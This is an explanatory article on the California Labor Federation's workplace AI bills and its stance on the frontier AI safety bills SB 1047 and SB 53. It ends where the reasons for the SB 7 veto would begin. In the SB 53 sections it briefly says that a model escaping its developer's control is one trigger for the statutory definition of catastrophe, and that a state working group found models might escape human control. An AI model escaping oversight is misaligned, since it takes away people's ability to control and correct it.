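# The California Labor Federation's workplace AI bills and its position on frontier AI safety legislation, 2024 to 2026

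## The federation and its AI agenda before the 2025 bills

The California Federation of Labor Unions, AFL-CIO, commonly called the California Labor Federation, is the state's main body of unions. Between 2024 and 2026 it proposed and campaigned for state laws on artificial intelligence at work, while the legislature also debated SB 1047 and SB 53, two bills on catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. The bills it sponsored, the bills it only supported and the arguments it made show whether it treated workplace AI and catastrophic risk as one cause, or focused on the workplace and left catastrophic risk to others.

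### The federation and its president

The California Labor Federation is made up of more than 1,300 affiliated unions with over 2.3 million members in trucking, retail, health care, government, entertainment and other industries, according to its April 3, 2024 press release, *Labor’s 2024 Legislative Priorities Reflect the Urgency to Shape the Future*. The federation gave more than $2.1 million to members of the Assembly and Senate in 2024, according to LAist's *Three bills would protect California workers from AI management*.

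Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, is a former state legislator. She told Levy Uyeda, in *Lorena Gonzalez is ready to unionize California*, that her first job in the labor movement was handing out food to striking workers in San Diego for a summer. She later ran the labor council there and entered the Assembly in 2013. Her best-known law, AB 5 of 2019, made companies treat gig workers as employees unless the companies could prove otherwise. Tech companies then won a ballot measure, Proposition 22, that took employee benefits away from many app-based workers. She also coauthored a law that stops employers from using algorithms to deny workers their breaks, according to The Markup's *Fearing AI Will Take Their Jobs, Workers Plan a Long Battle*. In January 2022 she announced that she would leave the Assembly to lead the federation from July, when its longtime chief, Art Pulaski, planned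 to retire (CapRadio, 2022).

Gonzalez thought that laws could not replace unions. She told Levy Uyeda that legislators were "just playing around the edges" until gig workers could organize.

Gonzalez also co-chairs a national task force with Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO. The AFL-CIO, the national federation of 63 unions to which the California body belongs, launched it in July 2025 to help its state federations win laws on AI and automation. The US Senate had just rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The task force planned model bills for other states, based partly on California's. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* (2025) quotes Gonzalez saying on a podcast that AI must not become "our next NAFTA," a reference to the 1990s trade agreement that sent manufacturing jobs to Mexico.

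By October she was using stronger language, saying in an AFL-CIO release that "unregulated AI poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity." In the same statement she promised to stand up to technology companies whose systems "harm workers without accountability," and the program announced in the release was mostly about workplaces. Although people who worry about catastrophic risk use similar language, the quotation alone cannot establish that the federation worked on that risk.

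### How a California bill moves, and what a sponsor does

In California, the sponsor of a bill is usually an outside group that brings a legislator an idea or a finished text and then campaigns for the bill (Micheli 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*). The legislator whose name is on the bill is called its author in California and its sponsor in Congress.

A legislator introduces a bill in one of the two houses, the 40-member Senate or the 80-member Assembly. One or more policy committees hear it and often amend it. An appropriations committee then estimates what it would cost the state. If the cost passes a fairly low threshold ($150,000 in the Assembly), the bill generally goes onto the "suspense file," a list of bills that the committee decides on twice a year at a rapid hearing. The chairs seldom explain their choices, according to the California Budget & Policy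 Center, and roughly one bill in three fails there. Most of the remaining bills need a simple majority on the floor, 21 votes in the Senate or 41 in the Assembly. The bill then goes through the same steps in the other house, and the first house must agree to any amendments made there. Finally, the governor signs the bill, lets it become law unsigned or vetoes it. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but this almost never happens, so a veto usually defeats a union's bill for the year.

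LeBov and Micheli (2023), in *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature*, describe the sponsor's lobbyist as almost an extra member of the bill author's staff, who drafts the text, writes the fact sheet, meets the committee staff and the governor's office, negotiates with opponents and finds witnesses. Steve Smith, a federation official, described a narrower role in KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself* (2015), saying that the federation works closely with the author and plays a big part in the public campaign. Sponsored bills are also more likely to become law. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, found that outside sponsors backed 40% of the bills introduced between 1993 and 2014 and more than 60% of those that became law. Sponsors may pick bills that were likely to pass anyway, but the link between sponsorship and passage held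 when Kroeger compared otherwise similar bills.

An organization needs only a letter to register support for a bill. Committee staff write an analysis of each bill before its hearing and typically list the organizations for and against it. The rules for being listed can be strict. The Senate Environmental Quality Committee's *Letters of Support and Opposition* requires a letter by the deadline with a plain "support" or "oppose," and excludes conditional positions. The letters are public records, but CalMatters (2026) reported that as of March 2026 the legislature did not post them online, so anyone who wanted them had to request them bill by bill.

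A name on the list is therefore good evidence that an organization approved of a bill, but not of how hard it worked to pass it. A missing name is harder to interpret, since the organization may have been neutral, late or in favor only with changes. Sponsorship records are also incomplete, because legislators disclose their sponsors voluntarily and some prefer not to. This hardly affects the federation's record for 2024, since it published its own list of sponsored bills.

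### Workplace software and frontier models

The workplace bills deal with fairly ordinary software. *Algorithmic management* is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, discipline or dismiss workers, such as a program that sets shifts in a store. An *automated decision system* is software that scores, ranks, recommends or decides about people, such as a tool that sifts résumés. *Job displacement* is the loss of jobs or hiring because technology does the work, as when a supermarket installs self-checkout machines and employs fewer cashiers.

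A *frontier model* is one of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. SB 53 defines it as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The store's shift-scheduling program requires far less computation, so a law on frontier models can leave it unregulated. A law on scheduling or dismissal would apply to an employer that used a frontier model for those tasks, but it would not address the model's role in a cyberattack, for example.

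### The 2024 bills

Five of the 17 bills that the federation announced in April 2024 dealt with technology, and none of the 17 dealt with frontier models. "We should never let robots replace us," Gonzalez said in the announcement. Four of the five make up the core of the agenda. (The fifth, SB 915, would have required a local ordinance before driverless commercial vehicles could operate in a city.)

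AB 2286 was the federation's second attempt to require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds, from large delivery vans to the heaviest trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a nearly identical bill in September 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that Gonzalez called that veto shocking and estimated that taking drivers out of trucks would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state. Newsom vetoed AB 2286 on September 27, 2024. In *AB 2286 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that 35 jurisdictions had authorized testing of heavy driverless vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them. He preferred draft rules from the Department of Motor Vehicles, which would phase in permits, keep the trucks on roads with speed limits of 50 miles per hour or more, and exclude passengers and hazardous loads. He added that his office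 had offered several rounds of amendments without success.

SB 1220 would have barred state and local agencies from using call-center services for public benefits in which AI or an automated decision system eliminated or automated a worker's core job. In *SB 1220 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) called a prohibition "premature" because his administration was still compiling an inventory of the high-risk systems that state agencies used. This was a reasonable argument for waiting only if the inventory was going to be informative. In 2025, the state's technology department let agencies report their own high-risk systems, and nearly 200 reported none. LAist noted that state agencies were using such systems or had used them before.

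The self-checkout bill, SB 1446, would have required grocery and drug stores with self-checkout to keep at least one staffed lane open, limit self-checkout to 15 items and assign one employee, free of other duties, to every two machines. Stores would also have had to give workers, their unions and the public 60 days' notice of any "consequential workplace technology." The definition of that phrase changed in committee. According to the staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1446* (2024), an early version was too broad because it covered anything that might "significantly impact" a job, which could include a new refrigeration system. The words "artificial intelligence" were too narrow, because many machines replace workers without it. The proposed amendments dropped both phrases and covered any technology that eliminates, automates or electronically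 monitors a worker's core tasks.

The bill's author, Senator Lola Smallwood-Cuevas, presented it to the committee mainly as a measure against shoplifting, with figures on how much stock disappears at self-checkout, while the federation's list called it the "Retail Worker Displacement Prevention and Staffing Act." Grocers, retailers and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. It passed the Senate by 25 votes to 12 and cleared the Assembly's appropriations committee on August 15, 2024. That committee sent it to the Rules Committee, where it stopped, according to FastDemocracy's *Grocery retail store and retail drug establishment employees* (2024). Smallwood-Cuevas tried again in 2025 with SB 442, which passed the Senate and stalled in the Assembly.

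Newsom signed only AB 2602, on September 17, 2024. The federation sponsored it with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to the Office of Assemblymember Kalra (2024), the bill's author. It applies to contract clauses that let a studio use a digital replica of a performer's voice or likeness in place of the performer's own work. According to SAG-AFTRA, such a clause now requires a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and representation by a lawyer or a union.

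AB 2286 and SB 1220 protected jobs most directly, by requiring a person in the cab or on the phone however good the technology became. The staffing provisions of SB 1446 did the same for cashiers, while its notice provisions let stores install any technology they announced in advance. AB 2602 also grew out of a fear of replacement, but it regulates how studios may use the technology rather than banning it. In both veto messages, Newsom objected to a ban as such, so he may have been willing to accept rules on use but not rules that reserved work for people. Four bills are thin evidence for that, and AB 2602 had other advantages, including feedback on its text that Kalra credited to the film and recording industries' trade associations.

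### The Sacramento conference of January 2025

Four months after the vetoes, on January 14, 2025, 256 people from 136 organizations met in Sacramento to plan what to do next. The federation organized the conference with several University of California labor centers and two nonprofits, TechEquity and Working Partnerships USA. Attendees included dock workers, nurses, teachers, home care workers, actors, state office workers, technologists and researchers.

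The organizers' report, *Making Tech Work for Workers*, sorts participants' own accounts into monitoring, algorithmic management and automation. They said employers had threatened home care workers with GPS tracking during visits to clients. They also said algorithms set gig workers' pay and sped up warehouse work until people were injured. At one port, according to participants, the number of mechanics fell from 300 to 20 after automated equipment arrived. The report does not name the port or say how long the cuts took. A nurse and a programmer both worried about losing the parts of their jobs that required judgment.

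People disagreed about which danger mattered most. Union representatives spoke at length about lost jobs in screenwriting, taxi driving, cashiering and other work. Annette Bernhardt, director of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, had told reporters earlier that she was less concerned about AI taking jobs than about algorithms treating people like machines. Gonzalez called workplace surveillance "the old boss with new tools." The organizers' list of harms does not include catastrophic risk from frontier models. The Markup's account of the event mentions SB 1047 once, in a passage about Amba Kak, who runs the research nonprofit AI Now Institute and planned to follow a similar bill in New York.

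The strategy put bargaining first, with legislation to support it. Union representatives unanimously urged workers to negotiate over AI in their contracts, and many wanted committees in which management would have to discuss a new technology before introducing it. Grocery workers and nurses both had contract talks coming that year. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, wanted bargaining and legislation to advance each other, particularly because he expected little help from the federal government.

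The participants wanted legislation to keep human operators in large trucks, but most of their proposals concerned how employers use technology. They wanted employers to tell workers about every system in the workplace, and not to track union organizing or use biased technology such as facial recognition. If an algorithm recommended firing or disciplining someone, a manager would have to make an independent assessment. Gonzalez was already working with labor leaders in Oregon, Massachusetts, Washington and Wisconsin on privacy and notice laws, and she did not want to leave these issues to state agencies. Two agencies were drafting AI rules at the time, but she pointed out that rules to protect workers from heat had taken most of a decade. Legislators had until February 21 to introduce their bills for the year, and the federation sponsored three on AI at work: SB 7, on automated decisions,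 and AB 1221 and AB 1331, on surveillance.

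## The federation's position on SB 1047 and SB 53, 2024 to 2025

While the federation campaigned for its own bills in 2024, Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco carried SB 1047, which aimed to stop the largest AI models from causing mass casualties or comparable damage. Newsom vetoed it. Wiener's narrower follow-up bill, SB 53, became law a year later. The federation sponsored neither bill. It is missing from five lists of SB 1047's supporters dated between April and October 2024, but is on a September 2025 list of SB 53's supporters.

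### SB 1047 and its veto

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, along with some models adapted from them. Legislative staff knew of no model that large at the time.

CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces official analyses of the bill's final version. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to shut the model down promptly. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm," meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage or similarly serious harm. The bill would have prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours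 to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to copy and run, feared that the shutdown rule would force them to build in a kill switch or be held responsible for copies they could not shut down. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes amendments that limited the duty to models under the developer's control.

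Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued a developer whose model killed or injured someone, damaged or stole property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for repeat violations. The bill did not make developers automatically liable for what third parties did with their models, and it did not change ordinary injury law.

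The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He wrote that a law based on a model's size could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

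The complaint about high-risk uses could have supported the federation's own bills, which regulate software by how employers use it. But it did not help them much. Newsom vetoed SB 7, which took that approach, in October 2025.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting, and Wiener built SB 53 around those recommendations. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 11 hearing, the bill sets no safety standard of its own. Developers must explain how they handle catastrophic risk and then do what they described.

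The heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow their own framework can cost them up to $1 million per violation.

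Smaller frontier developers publish a much less detailed report, with items such as the model's release date and intended uses. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the emergency office within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, notes that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

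Late amendments weakened SB 53. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Another change strengthened the bill by defining a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from more than 100 in the July text. The Senate gave final approval on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, and the bill became law on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

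### Which unions registered support

The earliest of the five SB 1047 lists is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). The committee's staff wrote that "labor organizations" supported the bill but listed only one, the District Council of Iron Workers. By June, SEIU California, the state council of the Service Employees International Union, had also registered support. For SB 53, the comparison is between the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis and its earlier *SB 53* (2025) of July 16.

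| Date of list | Bill | Prepared for | Unions in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2, 2024 | SB 1047 | Senate Judiciary Committee | Iron Workers |
| June 18, 2024 | SB 1047 | Assembly Privacy Committee | SEIU California |
| July 2, 2024 | SB 1047 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | Iron Workers, SEIU California |
| August 28, 2024 | SB 1047 | Senate floor | Iron Workers |
| October 7, 2024 | SB 1047 | Senate, after the veto | Iron Workers |
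| July 16, 2025 | SB 53 | Assembly Privacy Committee | Iron Workers, SEIU California |
| September 11, 2025 | SB 53 | Assembly Privacy Committee | The federation, Iron Workers, SEIU California |

The 2024 lists are too patchy to show that the federation took no position on SB 1047. SEIU California is missing from the August and October lists, although it had twice registered support in the Assembly, most likely because Senate staff worked from letters sent to the Senate. SAG-AFTRA backed the bill later in 2024 and is on none of the lists. The Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce appears as both a supporter and an opponent on the August and October lists.

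There is also no sign that the federation opposed SB 1047. It is not among the opponents on the April, June, August or October lists. Smallwood-Cuevas and Kalra, who carried two of the federation's bills that year, both voted for SB 1047. They might have done so over the federation's objections, but a serious union campaign against the bill would probably have left some trace.

This committee first listed the federation as a supporter of SB 53 between July 16 and September 11, 2025. Over those eight weeks, the list grew from 40 entries to 56. The 16 additions also included Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, and several parents' and youth groups. The federation joined after SEIU California and the Iron Workers. TechEquity, which had helped the federation organize the Sacramento conference in January, was already on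 the July list through its advocacy arm. It may have brought the federation in, but this is a guess.

It is also unclear which version of SB 53 the federation endorsed. The amendments that weakened the bill appeared on September 5, and committee staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The federation may have written in support of a bill that still included audits and protections for contractors.

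The September analysis does not give the federation's reasons, and the only letter of support it quotes is from Anthropic. Unions were listed as supporters but were not prominent in the public campaign for either bill. Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted eight supporters in its own release that month, none of them from a union. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, the office's August 2024 release on SB 1047, did not quote a union either, although two had registered support by then.

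### What SB 53 gives workers, and what it leaves out

SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers when they report dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the problem. The employees need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the disclosure rules, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

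California law already protected workers who reported suspected violations of the law. The main addition in SB 53 is therefore protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Current and former employees of AI companies had asked for this in a June 2024 open letter, because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

But only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents qualify under SB 53. Late amendments removed contractors, including outside auditors and testers who probe models for unsafe behavior. SB 1047 would have covered employees more generally, including those who worked for a developer's contractors.

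Even so, business groups treated the provision as a change to employment law. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected that SB 53 rewrote whistleblower rules "for just one industry." A union might welcome the change as a precedent to extend to other industries.

The other direct benefit is a role in planning CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and others who cannot afford the computing power available to large companies. If the state provides the money, a 14-member consortium will design the cluster and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. Three seats go to representatives of "impacted workforce labor organizations," chosen by the Speaker of the Assembly. Under the July version of the bill, the consortium was also to address how CalCompute could use the state's existing public employees. That version already included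 the labor seats, so Wiener did not add them in response to the federation's appearance on the September list, but they may have made the bill more attractive to the federation.

SB 53 does not regulate how employers use AI, and its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out even very large job losses. Suppose a company buys access to a frontier model and lays off 10,000 people whose work the model can now do. If each had earned $120,000 a year, they would lose $1.2 billion in annual pay. SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to damage to property, or loss of property, in a single incident, so lost wages probably do not count.

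The layoffs would fall outside the definition even if they met its other requirements, because the model must also have done one of three things, and replacing workers is not among them. The three are giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, and, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

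If a call center uses a cheap program to score its workers and fires those at the bottom, SB 53 does not apply because the program is too small. A workplace law such as SB 7 could apply, because it would regulate how the employer uses the score. But it would not necessarily help the 10,000 people in the first example, because a rule about how software selects people for dismissal does not limit how many people a company can dismiss.

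### Whether unions should put workplace laws first

The federation could support both workplace AI laws and frontier AI safety laws, and in 2025 it registered support for SB 53 while sponsoring three workplace bills. Its staff and political influence were limited, so it still had to decide where to campaign hardest. Most of the arguments recorded in the debates on SB 1047 and SB 53 came from other groups, so applying them to unions is an inference.

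One argument for unions to push frontier safety bills is that waiting could be disastrous. The International AI Safety Report, which the committee's staff cited, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may prove unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may make it too late to prevent the harm. Union members are as exposed as anyone else to an attack on a power grid or a hospital. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed such dangers in 2024 as "speculative fiction about imagined threats." That objection looked weaker by June 2025, when Newsom's working group found growing evidence that models could help novices with weapons and might escape human control.

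Another argument concerns corporate power. Economic Security California Action, which sponsored both bills, pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled much of the cloud computing and many of the large models that other firms depended on. Unions that bargain with large employers have reason to care about this. Early versions of SB 1047 required developers and computing companies to publish uniform prices, but the main remedy in SB 53 is CalCompute, which depends on future funding.

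The case for putting workplace laws first starts from harms that people already experience. Q8 Empowering Change, a nonprofit that wanted SB 1047 amended, objected to the bill's focus on long-term catastrophes over immediate harms. The committee's staff drew a similar distinction in 2025, listing workforce displacement among the risks that had "already had real-world impacts" and describing loss of human control as still debated. The counterargument is that the most common harms may not be the worst, and rules on scheduling and dismissal would not stop a model from helping someone build a weapon.

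Another, more practical argument for workplace laws is that the federation had far more to contribute to bills about dismissal and surveillance, where its members had direct experience and it had already done the organizing. Three other groups sponsored SB 53 and dozens supported it, so one more campaigner might have added little. The argument would be weaker if frontier safety bills were failing for lack of political influence, which unions can supply. SB 1047 did fail with few unions on record, but Newsom said he objected to its design, and SB 53 became law after Wiener changed the design.

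### Federal preemption

A federal ban on state AI laws would have threatened both SB 53 and the workplace bills, so unions and safety groups had reason to welcome the US Senate's rejection of such a ban in 2025. That shared interest does not show that they campaigned together against it, and neither do the support lists for SB 53, which cover only that state bill.

Not all of SB 53's supporters wanted states to keep the lead, either. Anthropic wrote in its letter that frontier safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level" but that California should not wait for Washington. The bill accommodates this view by letting the emergency office accept federal rules in place of its own reporting requirements if the federal rules are at least as strict. By contrast, the AFL-CIO's plan to spread workplace laws from state to state depended on states remaining free to pass them.

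## The 2025 workplace bills and the veto of SB 7

Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat who had co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Caucus in Congress, carried SB 7 for the federation and named it the "No Robo Bosses Act." The bill would have let employers keep managing workers with software if they told the workers and involved a person before disciplining or dismissing anyone. It did not reserve any jobs for people, unlike the truck and call-center bills that Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

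### What SB 7 would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Employment* (2025), covered employers of every size, including state and local governments, and protected independent contractors as well as employees. It applied to automated decision systems that "assist or replace" human judgment and materially affect people, but excluded spam filters, calculators and databases.

Employers would have had to give workers written notice at least 30 days before first using such a system for decisions that materially affected their pay, hours, schedules, assignments, evaluations or discipline, among other things. For systems already in use, the deadline would have been April 1, 2026. The notice had to describe the kinds of decisions involved, who created the software, the data it used and any work quotas it set or measured. Job applicants would have received a simpler notice,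 which could come in a job posting or an automatic reply.

The strictest rules covered discipline, termination and "deactivation," in which a company cuts off a worker's access to its app. An employer could not rely solely on software for these decisions. If it relied primarily on software, a human reviewer had to examine the output and gather other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the personnel file or witness interviews. The employer then had to tell the worker that it had used software and whom to contact about the decision. Once a year, the worker could request a copy of their own data from the past 12 months that was used in such a decision.

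If warehouse software flagged a worker for dismissal because she was too slow, SB 7 would have required a manager to review her score and anything else that might explain it, such as reports of a broken scanner. But the manager had to gather other information only "if any" existed, so a manager who looked, found nothing and dismissed her anyway would have complied.

In an October 3 letter, EFF's *Request for Signature* (2025), the federation, its allies and the digital rights group EFF asked Newsom to sign the bill. The letter described a stronger rule than the final bill contained, under which the reviewer "must also provide corroborating evidence." An earlier version of the bill had included that requirement.

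SB 7 also would have barred employers from using software to break employment or civil rights laws, infer protected traits such as religion or disability, or profile workers for exercising their legal rights. The bill would not have let a system use customer ratings as its only or primary data for employment decisions.

A union contract could waive all of these provisions if it did so explicitly and provided its own protection from algorithmic management. This fit the Sacramento conference's strategy of putting bargaining first.

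### What the amendments removed

The bill was originally much broader. According to *McNerney Introduces the 'No Robo Bosses Act' to Ensure Human Oversight*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, the March 2025 version required human oversight of hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. It also barred software from inferring a worker's credit history or emotional state. By July, the bill required only a notice for hiring decisions.

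The largest cuts came later, in the Assembly. The table compares the July 9 text, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Employment* (2025), with the final text.

| Subject | July 9 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline, termination and deactivation | Employers could not rely primarily on software, and a reviewer had to find supporting evidence | Employers could not rely solely on software, and a reviewer had to look for other relevant information |
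| Appeal | Within 30 days of the notice | None |
| Predicting workers' behavior | Banned | No general ban |
| Setting pay from individual workers' data | Banned, with exceptions | No specific rule |
| Workers' own data | Right to see and correct it | Right to see data used for discipline, termination or deactivation |
| Enforcement | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors, workers or their representatives | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
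| Civil penalty | $500 per violation | $500 |

The right to appeal was the most important loss for individual workers. Someone who had not taken part in the decision and had the power to overturn it would have had 14 business days to answer an appeal. If a dismissed worker won, the employer would have had 21 business days to reinstate them. The sponsors argued that appeals were needed to counter confirmation bias, since a human reviewer who starts from the software's output may look only for evidence that supports it. Employers replied that a small restaurant might have only one manager, who would be involved in every decision and so could not hear appeals. They also said that appeals conflicted with at-will employment, the rule that lets most California employers dismiss workers without giving a reason.

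Enforcement also became weaker. Under the July version, an employer that broke the rules in dismissing 200 workers could have faced $100,000 in civil penalties, assuming one violation per worker. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Employment* (2025) describes the final penalty as a flat amount rather than one for each violation. Courts could still have awarded punitive damages, but only in cases brought by the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor. Workers without a right to sue would have depended on the commissioner's office, which expected to spend about $603,000 on enforcement in the first year and said it would need more money to handle more than "a few dozen" complaints annually.

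The amended bill still required employers to tell workers about their right to correct their data, although the Assembly had removed that right.

### The two surveillance bills

SB 7 dealt mainly with how employers used data about workers, while the federation's other two bills dealt with how employers collected it. AB 1221 would have required notice of workplace surveillance tools and limited how employers could use worker data, emotion recognition and face recognition. AB 1331, by Assemblymember Sade Elhawary, would have barred employers from monitoring workers in private, off-duty areas, required employers to disable surveillance tools during off-duty hours, and set penalties for violations.

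The committee's staff cited UC Berkeley Labor Center research on hotel software that uses guest check-ins, service requests and sensor data to direct housekeepers and maintenance workers, reordering their tasks as conditions change. Other programs monitor office workers' computers and rank the workers by productivity and distraction. SB 7 would have required notice of such systems when they materially affected employment decisions, but it set few limits on monitoring.

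Neither surveillance bill reached Newsom in 2025.

### The evidence on algorithmic management

When SB 7 passed, Gonzalez said that "bosses should have souls," according to *CA Legislature OK's McNerney's 'No Robo Bosses Act' to Ensure Human Oversight*, a release from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. She argued that a person should answer for decisions that could cost someone their livelihood. The release also cited estimates that employers could choose from more than 550 "bossware" products for managing workplaces. That suggests a large market, but it does not show how many employers used the products or how often they made mistakes.

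Two national surveys came closer to measuring use. The sponsors cited a 2024 survey in which 40% of workers had experienced some form of automated task management, including 63% of Black workers, 52% of Latino workers and 35% of white workers. This was evidence that the technology was common and unevenly distributed, but task management includes ordinary scheduling and assignments, for which SB 7 required notice rather than human review.

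The second survey, cited in the October letter, found that 60% of managers used generative AI for decisions that affected employees, including raises, promotions and terminations, and 20% let software make final decisions without human input. Two thirds of the managers who used the tools had no formal AI training. The letter did not name the survey or give its sample size or question wording. The 60% could include managers who only asked a chatbot for advice about a raise. The 20% figure was more relevant to SB 7, which would have prohibited letting software make final discipline or dismissal decisions without human input.

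The sponsors' letter also said that drivers for Amazon Flex, Amazon's app-based delivery service, had reported losing their work because of traffic jams, road work and locked apartment complexes. It said nurses on the staffing apps ShiftKey and Clipboard had reported being deactivated for missing shifts when they were ill or their cars had broken down. A human reviewer might have caught these errors by asking what happened.

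The committee's staff gave a similar example from the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. A company put AI cameras in its delivery vans to score drivers on safety, and the system marked drivers down when other cars cut them off. Some drivers lost bonuses as a result. It is unclear whether SB 7 would have required human review in that case, because the final text did not define "discipline" or say whether withholding a bonus counted.

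Staff also cited research on whether software can predict what individuals will do. Angelina Wang and colleagues examined 47 such uses of machine learning in eight areas, including workplaces and criminal justice, and concluded that the tools often fell well short of their promised benefits. The journalist Hilke Schellmann tested a hiring tool by reading an irrelevant Wikipedia entry aloud in German and received high scores. These findings supported the ban on behavioral prediction more strongly than they supported the rules on dismissal, but the Assembly had removed the ban by September.

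One practice the sponsors objected to would probably have remained legal. They said software from a company called Teramind could use workers' debts and spending habits to flag them as likely to commit fraud. The final text would have barred employers from using such a tool to infer a protected trait or target workers for exercising their rights, but not from using it to predict fraud in general.

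The sponsors had plausible accounts of wrongful automated discipline, but no estimate of how often it happened or whether human managers made fewer mistakes. Human review can still be worthwhile if it prevents only a few errors, as long as it adds little work. The sponsors argued that it would add little, because employers discipline and dismiss workers far less often than they schedule them. But a hurried manager could approve whatever the software recommended, and the bill's final text gave workers no appeal if that happened.

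### The employers' case

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led a large coalition against SB 7. In CalChamber's *Request for Veto* (2025), sent to Newsom on September 18, the coalition objected that the bill covered employers of all sizes in every industry and regulated even low-risk software. The coalition had told the Assembly committee that it accepted the idea of notifying workers when software could lead to discipline or termination. It argued that extending notice to scheduling and task assignment would produce so many notices that workers would stop paying attention.

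The sponsors answered that workers would receive one notice when an employer introduced a system, and another only after discipline or dismissal. That would have meant few notices at a workplace with one or two systems, but more at a large employer with dozens.

The coalition also worried about safety. If software detected that a worker was not wearing protective equipment, the July version would have required independent evidence before the employer could discipline the worker. The final version largely met this objection by letting the employer act after a reviewer had checked the software's output and any other relevant information.

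SHRM (2025), an association of human resources professionals, objected mostly to the breadth of the bill's final text, not to the principle of human involvement. It wanted the bill to cover only software that "substantially" or "materially" assisted a decision, rather than any software that assisted one. It pointed out that "discipline" might include a verbal warning or a schedule change, so employers would not know when workers could request their data. It also thought that a small business should not have to notify and investigate an IT contractor before ending the contract. SHRM's letter cited its own finding that 80% of workers thought a human should always review AI before implementation.

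By September, the employers' best-known cost estimate no longer matched the bill. Encina Advisors' *Economic and Competitiveness Impacts of 2025 Priority Bills* (2025) estimated that even low rates of appeals and data requests could cost California businesses hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the coalition told legislators that the total could exceed $1 billion. The May estimate counted appeals over promotions and bonuses, and assumed that about 10.7 million employees could request their data. The final bill had no appeals and allowed data requests only in cases of discipline, termination or deactivation.

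Local governments also raised concerns, saying that they already bargained with unions over workplace technology and that hospitals and public safety agencies depended on scheduling software. The Assembly Appropriations Committee did not know how many state agencies used covered systems. As an illustration, it calculated that if ten agencies each hired two people at $150,000 apiece, the total would be $3 million a year, including work on appeals.

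### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed SB 7 on June 2, 2025, by 27 votes to 10. The Assembly passed an amended version on September 11 by 45 to 17, and the Senate accepted the amendments the next day by 28 to 9, according to LegiScan's *CA SB7*.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, two weeks after he signed SB 53. He agreed in his veto message, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), that unregulated use of these systems could harm workers in certain cases, but he gave three reasons for rejecting the bill.

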